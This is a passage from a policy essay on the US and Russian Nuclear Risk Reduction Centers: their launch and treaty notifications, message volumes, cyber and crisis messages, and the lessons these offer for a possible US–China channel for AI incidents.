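The American center is in the State Department and the Russian center is in the Defense Ministry, so every notice has to cross between departments in Washington but can reach the Russian military without leaving the ministry. Before a planned American missile test, the Defense Department gives the details to the State Department, and the center there sends them to Moscow. The notice arrives in the same ministry as the officers who watch for missile attacks. A Russian notice starts in that ministry, which also controls the missiles, and goes to the State Department, where the watch translates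 it and passes it to the Pentagon and other agencies.

Inspections added to this traffic within Washington. According to the State Department, the INF Treaty required the center to work closely with the Pentagon's On-Site Inspection Agency, which carried out inspections while the center handled the notices about them. The military deputy and the directive's arrangements for borrowing officers seem like sensible ways to make up for the center's distance from the Pentagon.

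In 1995, Norwegian scientists told the Russian Foreign Ministry in advance that they would launch a research rocket. For reasons still unknown, the notice never reached the Defense Ministry, and early-warning staff could not identify the rocket. Gottemoeller and Zhukov argue that the notice would have reached the right people if Norway could have sent it through the Russian center. They can't prove this, because a message can also get lost inside a single ministry, but it's a reasonable argument for delivering launch notices as close as possible to the people who might mistake a launch for an attack.

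The American choice of a civilian host has advantages too. On September 11, 2001, when the military link in the Pentagon was down, the State Department's center could still reach Moscow. A civilian host may also be better at distributing non-military messages. A defense ministry might treat a Chinese notice about a stolen AI model or a hospital network failure as a military problem, and the people who needed it most would probably work elsewhere.

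Beijing's choice of which agency hosts its center would therefore matter a great deal. If the Foreign Ministry hosted it, US officials would want to know how, and how quickly, a warning about a malfunctioning American drone would reach the Chinese military. If the military hosted it, they would have the same question about a warning involving a civilian system. The 1987 agreement regulates the link between the two centers in detail but doesn't cover how messages move between each center and the rest of its government.

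The Chinese government has some experience with the Russian center. According to Gottemoeller and Zhukov, the center belongs to the Defense Ministry's Treaty Compliance Directorate, and Russia also uses it for notifications under the 1996 and 1997 border agreements with China and three Central Asian states.

### Technical upgrades

The equipment has changed much more than the agreement's seven articles. By the mid-1990s, the two governments had agreed to replace the fax terminals with a system for transferring scanned files, which they expected to be fully working in late 1995. After the Soviet Union broke up, the American center set up similar links with Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine under separate agreements. In November 2011, it moved its link with Kazakhstan to a virtual private network, an encrypted connection over the internet.

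The American office kept some of its original systems until 2010. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the State Department then spent about two years modernizing the office and held an opening ceremony on October 24, 2012.

A year later, on October 7, 2013, Secretary of State John Kerry and Russian Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov signed an amendment to the agreement in Indonesia. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Sign New Hotline Pact*, the amendment replaced the old encrypted fax lines with encrypted digital ones, allowed the centers to use commercial communications channels and removed the language about floppy disks. It's a little odd that the fax lines still needed replacing 18 years after the switch to scanned files was due. Most likely, the earlier upgrade changed the terminals but left the old lines and wording in place.

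The negotiators of 1987 had partly prepared for this. Article 9 of Protocol II provides for meetings of technical experts to improve the system, and they could evidently change a good deal without rewriting the agreement. But because the protocol named a particular disk and transmission speed, two foreign ministers signed a document about obsolete equipment 26 years later. It would have been wiser to put the required security and reliability in the agreement and leave the hardware to a technical annex that experts could revise. An AI agreement would need this separation even more, because a list of models or tests could be out of date within months.

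The amendment was at least easy to adopt. Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith's *Executive Agreements Database* records that it entered into force the day it was signed. The two sides had prepared it for a Moscow summit that September. The summit never took place, but they signed the amendment a month later. Technical talks about modernizing the link have continued in more recent years.

### The working parts

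The 1987 design has seven parts. The two governments had to agree on five, but each chose its own host and staff. Washington could therefore pick a host for an AI center and start training staff before it had settled anything with Beijing.

| Working part | The 1987 arrangement | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Send the notifications that other agreements require, plus any message a government chooses to add; no crisis management | Both governments |
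| Host | State Department in Washington, Defense Ministry in Moscow | Each government alone |
| Staff | National staff; in Washington, a 24-hour watch with separate translators and link operators | Each government alone |
| Link | Two encrypted satellite circuits, separate from the hotline, with a text line between operators | Both governments |
| Formats | An agreed scope and layout for notifications | Both governments |
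| Routine traffic | Treaty notifications, service messages and a line test every two hours | Both governments, largely through other treaties |
| Review meetings | At least one a year on how the centers function, plus meetings of technical experts as needed | Both governments |

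## Treaty notifications and the workload under INF, START and New START

The centers had very little to send when they opened in April 1988. Protocol I required them to carry only two kinds of launch notice, which together excluded many missile tests. By the end of that year they had exchanged about 1,800 messages, nearly all under the INF Treaty, which the two governments signed after agreeing to create the centers. START and New START later increased the number of messages further. All three treaties gave the watch officers more events to report, each with a set form and usually a deadline.

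### The 1988 agreement on missile launches

The rules on missile tests had large gaps when the centers opened. According to the State Department, the 1971 agreement required notice only when a missile would leave its owner's territory in the direction of the other country. It therefore didn't require notice of a Soviet test that stayed within the Soviet Union. The 1972 agreement relied on the public warnings that keep ships and aircraft out of dangerous areas, and those warnings don't have to mention missiles.

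An unexpected missile test could cause alarm. According to *Pursuing A Missile Pre-Launch Notification Agreement with China as a Risk Reduction Measure* (Maloney, 2024), the Soviet Union tested four submarine-launched missiles in 1980, and the US warning system projected that one was heading for the United States. American officials held an emergency conference to assess the threat.

In 1982, Reagan had proposed advance notice of all long-range launches, and the START negotiators had since drafted procedures for it. In May 1988, with START still more than three years from signature, the Americans suggested making the launch notices a separate agreement, and the Soviets accepted. Shultz and Shevardnadze signed it in Moscow on May 31, and it took effect the same day. If the United States and China got stuck on a broader AI agreement, they could similarly sign one part of it separately, provided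 they found a part both would accept.

The main duty in the 1988 agreement takes one sentence. At least 24 hours before launching an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, a government must give the other side three facts through the centers:

- the planned date
- the launch area
- the impact area, where the missile's reentry vehicles (the parts that would carry warheads in a war) will come down

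Much of the remaining text limits what the sender must reveal. For a launch from a submarine, the sender can name just a sea or a quarter of an ocean, which doesn't reveal where the submarine is. The sender must give coordinates for the impact area but can make the area as large as it likes. A notice stays valid for four days, counting from the planned date, and the sender doesn't have to report a postponement within those days or a cancellation, so the receiver may watch for a missile that is never launched. That drawback seems acceptable because the notice lets the receiver recognize a test while revealing almost nothing about the missile.

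The American center's first notification, on April 6, 1988, almost certainly came under one of the older agreements. The White House spokesman, Fitzwater (1988), described the centers' earliest traffic that way in a statement that September. At the American center's tenth anniversary, Eric Newsom, a State Department official, said that the launch agreement had required the first notification, but nobody had signed that agreement by April 6.

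### One launch notice from start to finish

When the United States plans to test an unarmed missile over the Pacific, the Defense Department drafts a notice and sends it to the center, usually electronically. While New START was in force, the drafter used Format 15, a template in the treaty's annex on notifications, which the Defense Department has posted. Format 15 has fields for the three facts in the 1988 agreement. It also has fields for whether there will be one launch or several, the radio frequencies on which the missile will broadcast its flight data, and any other remarks.

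Every notice also has an identification code. The code ANC/SOA 22-0417/15, for example, would identify the American center's 417th notification of 2022 under the treaty, sent in Format 15. A later message that changes or explains the notice cites this code so the reader can find the original.

At the center, a watch officer proofreads the draft and checks that it follows the format and the treaty. Other staff then review it, according to the State Department's *NRRC Watch Center*. The officers follow written procedures, which support staff update in consultation with other agencies. After clearance, the center sends the notice in English within the time window set by the drafting agency or the treaty.

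USIS Washington File's *Transcript* (1998) describes how messages reached Moscow with the equipment of the 1990s. At the anniversary ceremony, Deputy Secretary of State Strobe Talbott pressed a key to send a greeting to Moscow, and the center's staff director, Hal Kowalski, explained the route. A device split the encrypted message into two signals, which went by land line to stations in West Virginia and Maryland. Two satellites relayed them to ground stations at Vladimir and Dubna in Russia, and land lines carried them on to the Russian center. The trip normally took 30 to 45 seconds. Kowalski saw no reason to make it faster, and more speed would add little when the sender has to give a day's notice.

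Each side's staff translate the other's notices and pass them to their own government. If a Russian message is urgent, an American watch officer telephones military and intelligence agencies before preparing the written version. The fixed format makes translation much easier because most of the wording is the same every time, and a computer can sometimes do the work. The State Department says a treaty requires a Russian speaker on every shift. The 1987 agreement has no such clause, so the requirement presumably comes from a later treaty.

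The last step is to check the notice against what happens, so the receiving government doesn't have to rely much on the sender's word. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Notifications*, written for START, describes notifications as an aid to understanding activities that satellites and other national monitoring systems detect. If a missile launches from the announced area on the announced date and heads for the announced part of the ocean, the officers watching it have good reason to treat it as a test. If any of these details don't match, they know to look more closely.

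### INF eliminations and inspections

The INF Treaty came into force on June 1, 1988, and soon dominated the centers' work. The State Department reports that almost all of the 1,800 messages exchanged by the end of that year concerned INF. That is more than eight a day if they are spread over the treaty's first seven months.

Under the treaty, a government sent a notice before it destroyed weapons and before it sent inspectors. At the 1998 ceremony, John Holum, a senior arms control official, described the usual sequence. A notification gave the coordinates of an activity, and the Americans might then take satellite pictures of the site. Arms control treaties often required the owner to leave dismantled weapons in the open so that satellites could photograph them. If the Americans still had doubts, they could send an inspection team at short notice, and the center would tell the other side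 that the team was coming.

Kowalski counted inspection notices among the more critical messages his office received. They were routine but required quick action, because a foreign team was on its way and someone had to meet it.

The INF Treaty kept the centers very busy while there were missiles to destroy, but by 2001 the two sides had eliminated the missiles and inspections had ended. The American center exchanged only 12 INF notifications in 2017 and two in 2019, according to the table its director gave to Gottemoeller and Zhukov. An AI channel that depended on one large task, such as a single exchange of safety information, could also have little to do once that task was finished.

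### The 1989 agreement on exercises

A large military exercise can look like preparation for an attack, particularly when it involves nuclear bombers. In September 1989, Secretary of State James Baker and Shevardnadze signed an agreement in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, that requires at least 14 days' notice of such exercises through the centers. It took effect on January 1, 1990, and has no end date.

The agreement's text, as posted by the Defense Department, requires each side to announce "one major strategic forces exercise" with heavy bombers in each calendar year. That duty is narrower than most summaries suggest. The State Department, for example, has described it as covering any major strategic exercise with heavy bombers. Under the posted text, a government could apparently hold a second exercise without announcing it and still comply. The agreement therefore guarantees the centers only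 two messages a year, one in each direction.

### What START added

START went much further because it limited the numbers of many kinds of weapons, including missiles, launchers and bombers. Each government declared what it had and then had to keep the declaration up to date. START's *Protocol on Notifications* attached a deadline to nearly every type of change. A few of them show the range:

| Event | Deadline for the notice |
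|---|---|
| Plan to convert or eliminate a weapon | 30 days before work starts |
| Major strategic exercise with heavy bombers | 48 hours before it starts |
| Relocation of a mobile missile launcher | 24 hours before departure |
| Bomber visit to another base lasting over 24 hours | 8 hours after the visit passes 24 hours |
| Move of a missile that is not deployed | 48 hours after the move ends |
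| Most other changes in the declared data | 5 days after the change |
| Complete update of the declared data | 30 days after each six-month period |

The longest notice periods gave the other side time to act. For example, a government that planned to produce missiles at a new factory had to announce it at least 90 days before the first missile left. According to the official analysis, the other side might need that time to prepare a permanent monitoring post at the factory gates. When a missile moved from a depot to a repair shop, only its location on a list had to be updated, so notice two days later was enough.

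START also required something close to an incident report. If a government lost a missile or another counted weapon in an accident, it had five days to report the approximate location, the assumed date and the circumstances, "if such circumstances are known". The protocol allowed the first report to be incomplete, as the first report of an AI incident may also be. But the notice was meant to keep the weapons count accurate, and five days would be far too slow for a warning about an incident that was still spreading.

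In a crisis, either side could declare an "operational dispersal" under START, move its forces out of their usual bases so that they would be harder to destroy, and suspend most of the treaty's notifications. It still had to announce missile launches, which was a separate duty, and give notice of any conversions or eliminations still under way. The exception was probably unavoidable, since no government would announce where it was hiding its missiles. But it meant that most START notices could lawfully stop just when each side was most anxious about the other's forces.

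Some of the messages sent through the centers were not required by a treaty. In 1994, Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed that their centers would exchange quarterly descriptions of their long-range nuclear forces and planned reductions. The State Department says that this exchange supplemented START for 15 years. Two leaders can evidently create regular reporting by political agreement. But Clinton and Yeltsin could build on START's categories and counting rules, and the United States and China have no equivalent for AI.

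### New START and individual weapons

START required the governments to report the serial numbers, or "unique identifiers", of missiles made for mobile launchers. New START, which expired in February 2026, extended this to every long-range missile and heavy bomber it covered, so analysts could follow individual weapons as well as totals.

For a solid-fueled missile, the first notice might be Format 9, which reports that it has left the factory. Format 3 covers later changes in the declared data, such as a move to a new base, and includes the weapon's type, location and identifier, the date and the new total. To destroy the missile, its owner sends Format 21 to announce the plan, Format 22 when work starts and Format 23 when it finishes. Inspectors can compare the identifiers they find at a base with this history, so they could detect a false notice years later.

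The annex contains 42 of these formats, numbered from 2 to 43. Thirteen concern inspections and exhibitions of weapons, and some of these cover routine details such as flight plans, passport numbers and the number of men and women on an inspection team. Two others deal with complaints about poor recordings of missile flight data. Once the formats had been negotiated, an inspection could go ahead without diplomats arguing over arrangements such as airport transport.

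The negotiators also expected some messages to cause confusion. A government that doesn't understand a notice can ask about it with Format 41, and the sender can answer or correct a mistake with Format 42. Format 43 is almost blank and covers anything about the treaty that the other formats don't. These three would be among the easiest to adapt for AI because they contain nothing specific to missiles.

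Most of the others would be much harder to adapt. According to the State Department (2023), the fundamental purpose of most New START notifications is to help each side verify that the other is complying with the treaty. Launch and exercise notices can prevent a false alarm even between countries that have no limits on their weapons. A notice that a particular missile has moved to a different base is useful mainly because the other side is counting missiles. The United States and China have not agreed to any limits on AI models or computing power, so they have nothing comparable to count.

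### How many messages the centers handled

The American center sent and received 15,000 notifications in 1997, according to the transcript of Newsom's remarks on its tenth anniversary. Talbott expected roughly the same number in 1998. The 15,000 figure is the most quoted measure of the centers' workload, but it is easy to misread as a total for the decade when given as it is in Gottemoeller and Zhukov, who report Newsom saying that the center had "sent and received 15,000 notifications".

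Most of those messages did not involve the Washington–Moscow link. By 1997 the American center was serving nearly 20 agreements, including multilateral treaties on conventional forces and chemical weapons. Porth (1998) reports a separate count for the link, given by the head of the Russian center. In ten years, his staff had sent the Americans more than 7,900 notifications and received more than 9,850, a total of about 17,750, or roughly five a day.

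Notifications continued at a similar pace under New START. The two sides had exchanged over 1,800 by the end of 2011 and 19,852 by the spring of 2020, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working*. The total had passed 25,000 by early 2023, an average of just under six a day over 12 years.

The American center's figures for 2022 show how this compared with its other work:

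| Agreement | Subject | Received | Sent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New START | Long-range nuclear forces | 891 | 1,182 | 2,073 |
| Vienna Document | Military forces and activities in Europe | 1,561 | 36 | 1,597 |
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty | Tanks, artillery, aircraft and other non-nuclear weapons | 844 | 55 | 899 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Chemical weapons and related inspections | 77 | 122 | 199 |
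| Hague Code of Conduct | Missile and space launches | 66 | 114 | 180 |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | Underground nuclear tests | 7 | 7 | 14 |

New START's 2,073 messages averaged 5.7 a day. The center handled just under 5,000 messages in total that year, including a few smaller categories, or between 13 and 14 a day. This is about a third of the 1997 figure, although the center may have counted differently in the 1990s.

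New START produced more messages than any other agreement, but the two on conventional forces in Europe together produced 2,496, about half of the total. Nearly all of those were incoming, because the United States is only one of dozens of countries that report on the same network. The center sent far more messages about nuclear weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention produced less than a tenth as many messages as New START, even though nearly every country belongs to it. The number of messages depends much more on how often members must report than on how many members there are or how dangerous the weapons are.

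The United States also sent more New START notifications than it received in every year from 2017 to 2022, by about three to two overall. A government that moves its bombers and missiles more often has more to report, so the imbalance doesn't mean that Russia was hiding something.

In 2022 governments still sent messages under a few agreements when they presumably had nothing to report. The United States and Russia have not tested a nuclear weapon since the early 1990s, but in each of the six years the center sent seven notifications under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty and received seven. Similarly, under START, if some parts of a government's declared data hadn't changed in six months, it could send a statement saying so instead of repeating the figures.

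### Why routine, preauthorized messages matter

In 2022 the American center sent more than three New START notifications a day. If a minister had needed to approve each one, the system would have been unworkable, or the minister would soon have stopped reading them. The notifications were preauthorized, so agencies and watch officers only had to report the agreed events correctly. Watch officers still checked every draft, and other staff reviewed it.

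Preauthorization also makes a message less political. When a notice is optional, an official has to decide whether a rival deserves it, and the rival may wonder why the official sent it. When notice of a missile test is compulsory, the rival has less reason to read it as a favor or a threat. A launch without notice then suggests a mistake or a broken promise.

The second benefit of routine traffic is practice. In 1988 the American center had three computers in a small corner of the State Department's operations center. Ten years later it had seven communications systems, and its staff were writing some of their own message-processing software. They would have had little reason to build this for a link that officials used once every few years. Kowalski also valued having a written record of important messages and a defined office to deal with in the Russian Defense Ministry.

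Testing the line every two hours provides only some of this practice. The tests don't expose translators to difficult terminology or show whether the right person at the Pentagon receives and understands a message. Only real notifications or good exercises can do that.

Gottemoeller and Zhukov argue that the volume of notifications shows the centers' predictability, reliability and timeliness. The figures support the first two better than the third, because an annual total doesn't measure delays. Gottemoeller and Zhukov also acknowledge that the number of messages doesn't prove that the centers reduced the risk of war. The argument for routine traffic is therefore mostly that it keeps the centers ready. This is a good argument, but sending launch notices every week mainly trains staff to send routine messages. A senior official must still decide what to say in an unusual message, and daily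 practice at the center doesn't train that official.

The bigger weakness is that routine traffic depends on the agreements that require it. After Russia suspended New START in 2023, US officials told Time that they expected Russian notifications to fall to less than a tenth of their 2019 level. Traffic on an AI channel would probably start closer to that reduced level than to the 2019 one. Washington and Beijing could make up some of the difference with scheduled reports, including reports that nothing had happened. A monthly message of that kind would reveal very little, but it would give both offices practice in writing, translating and delivering messages in an agreed format.

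Beijing might find even this uncomfortable. Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe the Chinese government as "not at all accustomed" to routine communications without constant oversight from above. China's record on missile launch notifications is more encouraging. Maloney reports that China and Russia signed a launch notification agreement in 2009 and extended it in 2020 for ten years. It covers missiles with ranges over 2,000 kilometers, but only when they fly toward the other country. Washington and Moscow closed a similar gap in their own arrangements in 1988.

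China gave the United States a day's notice before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024. The two countries had no launch notification agreement at the time, so China chose to give notice and would have to make that choice again before its next test.

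## Crisis messages, cyber incidents and evidence that the centers reduce risk

Treaty notifications provide little evidence of how the centers would handle a surprise, because both governments know what to expect. The short public record of other uses consists mainly of a message on September 11, 2001, an exchange about the 2016 US election, and a few cyber notifications. These cases are the closest to what an AI incident channel would do, and they are some of the best available evidence on whether the centers reduce risk.

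### The message of September 11, 2001

After the attacks of September 11, the United States raised its forces to DEFCON 3, the middle of its five levels of military readiness. US officials worried that Russia might see this as a threat. The usual military link with Moscow was down. It ran through the Pentagon, which a hijacked airliner had just hit, so Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, sent a message to the Russian Defense Ministry through the State Department's center.

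The message, which Gottemoeller and Zhukov reproduce, was two sentences. The first reported the move to DEFCON 3, and the second said that this was "not directed at Russia" and was due to "current emergency situations". No treaty required the message and no format existed for it, but the goodwill clause in the 1987 agreement let Armitage send it.

It's harder to say what difference the message made. Time describes the center's link to Moscow as the only one "left standing", which is probably an overstatement. Vladimir Putin was the first national leader to call President George W. Bush after the attacks, so the two governments evidently had other ways to reach each other, though perhaps not as quickly. The attacks were also televised worldwide, which gave Russian officers an obvious explanation for the alert. Gottemoeller and Zhukov cite no evidence that Moscow was alarmed before the message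 arrived or calmer afterward.

The episode does show that the center could deliver an unplanned message in an emergency when the military link could not. State Department officials call it the clearest example of the center's purpose and keep a framed copy of the message on the office wall. But any office would highlight its successes, and because the link's traffic is confidential, outsiders can't easily find out about ad hoc messages that achieved nothing or caused confusion.

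### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

Gottemoeller and Zhukov contrast September 11 with a case when nobody used the centers. On January 25, 1995, a US–Norwegian team launched a large research rocket from Norway's northern coast to study the northern lights. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, officers at Russia's Olenegorsk radar station saw an altitude and range much like those of a Trident missile from an American submarine. Even a single missile could alarm Russian planners, who thought the United States might begin an attack by exploding one warhead high in the atmosphere to blind their radars.

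Norway's Foreign Ministry had given notice about a month earlier, in a letter to the embassies in Oslo dated December 21, 1994. The letter listed the types of rocket and detailed coordinates for where their stages would fall. But the scientists had to wait for the right conditions, so the launch could take place on any morning in a period of almost four weeks. The ministry also told the embassies that they didn't need to reply.

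The usual explanation is that the notice got lost somewhere between Russia's Foreign Ministry and its warning crews. But it may have been filed properly without anyone noticing that this rocket was much bigger than the hundreds that had flown from the same range before. In that case, faster delivery would not have been enough without a reader who could recognize that the launch was unusual.

The Moscow center had been open for almost seven years by then, but the 1988 launch agreement covered only American and Soviet long-range missiles, so no rule required the Norwegian notice to go there. Norway and Russia could have arranged to use the center. More simply, because Americans were part of the team, Washington could have sent Moscow an ad hoc message, as it did in 2001. Apparently nobody thought of it, which is a basic weakness of any channel that depends on optional messages. The danger of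 a misunderstanding was obvious on September 11, but the scientists in January 1995 considered their rocket harmless.

Accounts of how close the incident came to war differ enormously. Gottemoeller and Zhukov call it perhaps one of the closest nuclear calls ever, and say that President Boris Yeltsin and his commanders considered for several minutes whether to activate the "nuclear briefcases" that link them in an emergency. Peter Vincent Pry, a former CIA official, called it the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age.

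Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) includes both such accounts and much calmer ones. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russia's nuclear forces, rated the danger at about three out of ten. He thinks the alarm probably reached the command center of the early-warning force but not Yeltsin. He says Russia's system isn't designed to launch anything in response to a single missile, and its standard procedure is to wait for nuclear explosions on Russian territory. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, accepts that the alert activated Yeltsin's briefcase but says the alert ended within minutes and reportedly never reached missile base crews.

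Several people also had reasons to exaggerate. Yeltsin announced that he had used his briefcase for the first time, and a reporter for the newspaper *Kommersant* suggested that he wanted to remind the West of Russia's nuclear power while the war in Chechnya made its army look weak. The officers who ran the warning system wanted to prove their worth because a rival service was trying to take over their units. Podvig finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene for Yeltsin the next day.

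Podvig's account seems more reliable because it explains how the Russian system works, while the alarming versions rely heavily on Yeltsin's story. The rocket launch is therefore a good example of a failed notice, but not of a near war. A better notice would have been worthwhile because it would have spared Russian officers a false alarm, but it probably would not have prevented a nuclear war.

### The cyber measures of 2013

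In June 2013, the United States and Russia agreed to use the centers for cyber incidents as well. *Joint Statement by President Barack Obama and President Vladimir V. Putin* (Obama and Putin, 2013) announced links at three levels of government. The two countries' computer emergency teams would exchange technical information, such as signs of malware. The centers would carry urgent messages that might prevent a misunderstanding. Senior officials in the White House and the Kremlin would have a direct line for managing a crisis.

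The centers' role in handling cyber incidents was easy to set up because they already had an office, a communications link and staff on watch. The White House's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security* describes this role as making "formal inquiries about cybersecurity incidents of national concern". It doesn't define such an incident or set a deadline for answering an inquiry.

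A government that inquires about a cyberattack is asking a rival to explain something that has already happened, rather than describing its own plans as it does when it announces a missile test. The question can easily sound like an accusation. The rival may not know the answer, since criminals or a third country may be responsible, or it may know and lie.

AI incidents would probably require both notices and inquiries. A government whose own system had malfunctioned could send a notice, similar to a missile launch notice but not planned in advance. A government that found a strange AI agent in its power grid would have to ask the other government about it, and that inquiry would have the same problems as one about a cyber incident.

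### The 2016 election warning

The American government first used this cyber channel on October 31, 2016, eight days before the presidential election. Press reports described a warning to Moscow over the "red phone", and statements from both governments support the main facts. CyberScoop quotes the White House confirming that it contacted Russia that day about malicious activity aimed at state election systems. In Fox Business' *Russian official offers to unveil correspondence with US*, Nikolai Murashov, an official at Russia's cybersecurity agency, gave the same date for the first American request.

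There is some confusion about which channel was used. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* calls it the "cyber hotline", which could also describe the White House–Kremlin line. CyberScoop and NBC News both identify it as the link between the risk reduction centers. They are almost certainly right, because the White House–Kremlin line was for voice calls, while the committee describes a series of written messages and got its record of them from the State Department, which houses the American center.

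The first message referred to the US government's October 7 public accusation against Russia and to the scanning of state election systems. According to NBC News, it also warned that the law of armed conflict applies in cyberspace and that the United States would hold Russia to it. Washington later sent technical details. Moscow replied that it had no connection with the activity and that some of it had affected Russia too. The committee counted eight messages, four from each side, and judged that only three contained substantive information.

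Russian officials give a different account. In The Moscow Times' *Russia Reveals US Appeals for Help in Election Hacking Investigation* (2017), Oleg Khramov of Russia's Security Council describes the first request as a vague document that repeated media reports. A second request, in early 2017, included specific internet addresses. Khramov claims that Russia gave "exhaustive answers" and that Washington never followed up. His complaint about the first message is believable, since the committee's description also suggests that much of it was already public. His claim about Russia's answers is harder to reconcile with the committee's count. Publishing the correspondence would settle some of this, and Murashov offered in 2018 to do so if Washington agreed.

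By late October, the CIA director had raised the interference with the head of Russia's security service, and President Barack Obama had confronted Putin in person and then sent him a written warning, so Washington was not really using the center to find out what was happening. Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, told the committee that the United States used the cyber channel in response to frequent Russian complaints that it wasn't using the standard official channels, and not to escalate. Even a formality like this has some value, because it deprives the other side of an excuse.

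The committee found that the high-level warnings "may or may not have tempered" Moscow's activity. Russia continued to spread stolen emails, run covert social media campaigns and penetrate state voting infrastructure through Election Day. At the time, senior American officials thought the warnings had worked, and James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told a House committee that the activity "seemed to have curtailed". A long investigation later showed that they were at least partly wrong.

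### SolarWinds and the 2021 renaming

The American center also carries cyber notifications within the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose 57 members include the United States and Russia. The OSCE adopted 11 voluntary cyber measures in 2013 and five more in 2016. One of these measures lets members exchange views over the OSCE communications network that already carried their reports on conventional forces.

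According to Gottemoeller and Zhukov, governments first used this notification system to report the SolarWinds attack in fall 2020. Hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to widely used network software and reached several US government agencies. Gottemoeller and Zhukov base this account on an interview with the center's director and don't describe the notice's contents. They explain that the center's role is to share information with OSCE partners about who was behind an attack.

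This may be a better precedent for AI than the 2016 warning. A government that has been attacked can share what it learned without asking anyone to admit responsibility. For example, an American or Chinese report on a stolen AI model could be useful even if it didn't name the thief. The information would still be sensitive, but sending it would not necessarily be hostile.

OSCE members have been less willing to use a more confrontational measure adopted in 2013, which encourages a government that suspects another member of involvement in a serious cyber incident to consult it privately. *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures* (Pleil, 2025) reports that no government had yet done so in a real case. Germany and Switzerland led the work on procedures for such consultations, and members practiced them in exercises in 2024 and 2025.

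In February 2021, the State Department announced that a presidential memorandum had renamed the American center the National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center. The memorandum also reaffirmed the center's role in communicating with willing partners. The new name mostly reflected how far the center's work had spread beyond nuclear weapons. In late 2020, the State Department had already described the center's job as serving arms control treaties and "security-building agreements", a phrase broad enough to cover AI.

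### Twenty-six cyber notifications in six years

The American center recorded 26 cyber notifications from 2017 to 2022 across the US–Russian and OSCE systems combined. New START produced 12,892 notifications in the same period, almost 500 times as many.

The center handled one cyber notification every 12 weeks on average, but 14 of the 26 went in one direction in a single year. Some of the 2017 messages may belong to the exchange about the election, which continued into that year. Because the published figures combine the two systems, the number between Washington and Moscow could be much lower than 26.

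Governments sent few messages even though there were plenty of incidents to report. In 2017, the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, and in 2021 a ransomware attack shut down a major American fuel pipeline. One reason they sent so few is that a report of an intrusion can reveal how the victim detected it and which of its systems are weak. Pleil notes that governments may also stay silent because they can't reliably identify the attacker or because naming one would be politically awkward.

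A cyber message is also harder for the receiving government to check than a launch notice. Pleil points out that malware is easy to copy and hard to count, and that inspectors would need access to sensitive systems, which could expose those systems' vulnerabilities. Many cyber tools can also be used for both attack and defense. The sender therefore gives up information that proves little and that the receiver may not believe.

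This suggests that a voluntary US–China channel for AI incidents would carry a handful of messages a year, and perhaps none. It could still be useful, since the center sent its most famous message voluntarily and one good warning could justify years of quiet. But incidents alone are unlikely to keep the staff in practice. If five teams shared the watch, for example, and messages arrived as rarely as the cyber notifications did, each team would handle fewer than one a year.

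The officers who handled the cyber notifications were already in practice because they handled thousands of treaty messages a year. An AI channel inside the existing American center would benefit from some of that experience, but a new office with no other duties would not. The Chinese end would also lack it unless Beijing gave the job to an office that was already busy.

The OSCE partly solves this problem by having its staff run regular communication checks on the officials whom members have named as cyber contacts. In some checks, the contacts only answer a simple question, while in others they work through a complex scenario with colleagues from other countries. Washington and Beijing could do the same without agreeing to report any real incident.

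Low traffic also makes silence hard to interpret. When all reports are voluntary, a quiet month could mean that nothing happened, that an incident went unnoticed, or that the other government chose not to report it. The channel can still help with incidents that governments choose to report, but it can't reassure either side about unreported ones.

### Whether anyone can measure the effect

No one can know what would have happened since 1988 without the centers. Gottemoeller and Zhukov acknowledge that there is little public evidence of a causal link between the centers' work and the absence of an accidental nuclear war. They also recognize that the usual standards for judging risk reduction are unreliable. One could call every measure a success as long as nobody uses a nuclear weapon, or treat Russia's recent nuclear threats as proof that the whole effort has failed, but neither approach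 isolates what the centers contributed.

Nuclear risk is hard to measure because cases of nuclear use are extremely rare and because the risk depends on what leaders believe and intend, according to a 2023 National Academies study cited by Gottemoeller and Zhukov. They concede it isn't self-evident that transparency always makes both sides safer, but argue that predictability matters more in dangerous times.

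Message counts can't establish whether the centers reduce risk, and they can even rise as risk rises. A government may send more notifications because it is moving more missiles in response to worsening relations. OSCE figures are also weak evidence. By 2022, 98% of members were implementing the cyber measures, but a country counted if it had implemented at least one of the 16. Pleil argues that such figures leave out part of the benefit, since regular dialogue builds trust. That may well be true, but it makes the benefit even harder to check.

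Gottemoeller and Zhukov propose to judge the centers by their predictability, reliability and timeliness. In practice, this means somebody quickly answers the message and passes it to the right agencies. The Norwegian notice failed these tests, and a government building an AI channel should try to pass them. They are sensible tests of a communications office, but weaker tests of whether the office makes war less likely.

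As far as the public record shows, the link worked in 2016, when Moscow received the American messages and replied. Russia's interference operation continued anyway. Gottemoeller and Zhukov could fairly reply that the interference was deliberate, whereas the centers are meant to prevent accidents and misunderstandings. But their direct evidence on accidents and misunderstandings consists mainly of September 11, when Moscow had other reasons not to panic, and a Norwegian rocket launch that probably did not bring the world close to war. Their conclusion that the centers have been effective in minimizing the risk of miscalculation is plausible, but it goes beyond what these two cases support.

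The officials who use a channel aren't necessarily good judges of it either. In 2016, US officials believed that their warnings had restrained Russia, partly because they couldn't see everything Russia was doing. Officials who send a reassuring message and then see no crisis could make a similar mistake, giving the message some of the credit even if the crisis was never going to happen.

Early-warning crews may have better evidence in their records. They have presumably tracked many launches with advance notice and some without, using much the same radars and procedures. If unannounced launches led to more or longer alarms, that would be fairly direct evidence that notices prevent misunderstandings. The records are surely secret, and the two kinds of launch would differ in other ways, but the comparison would be much more informative than another count of messages.

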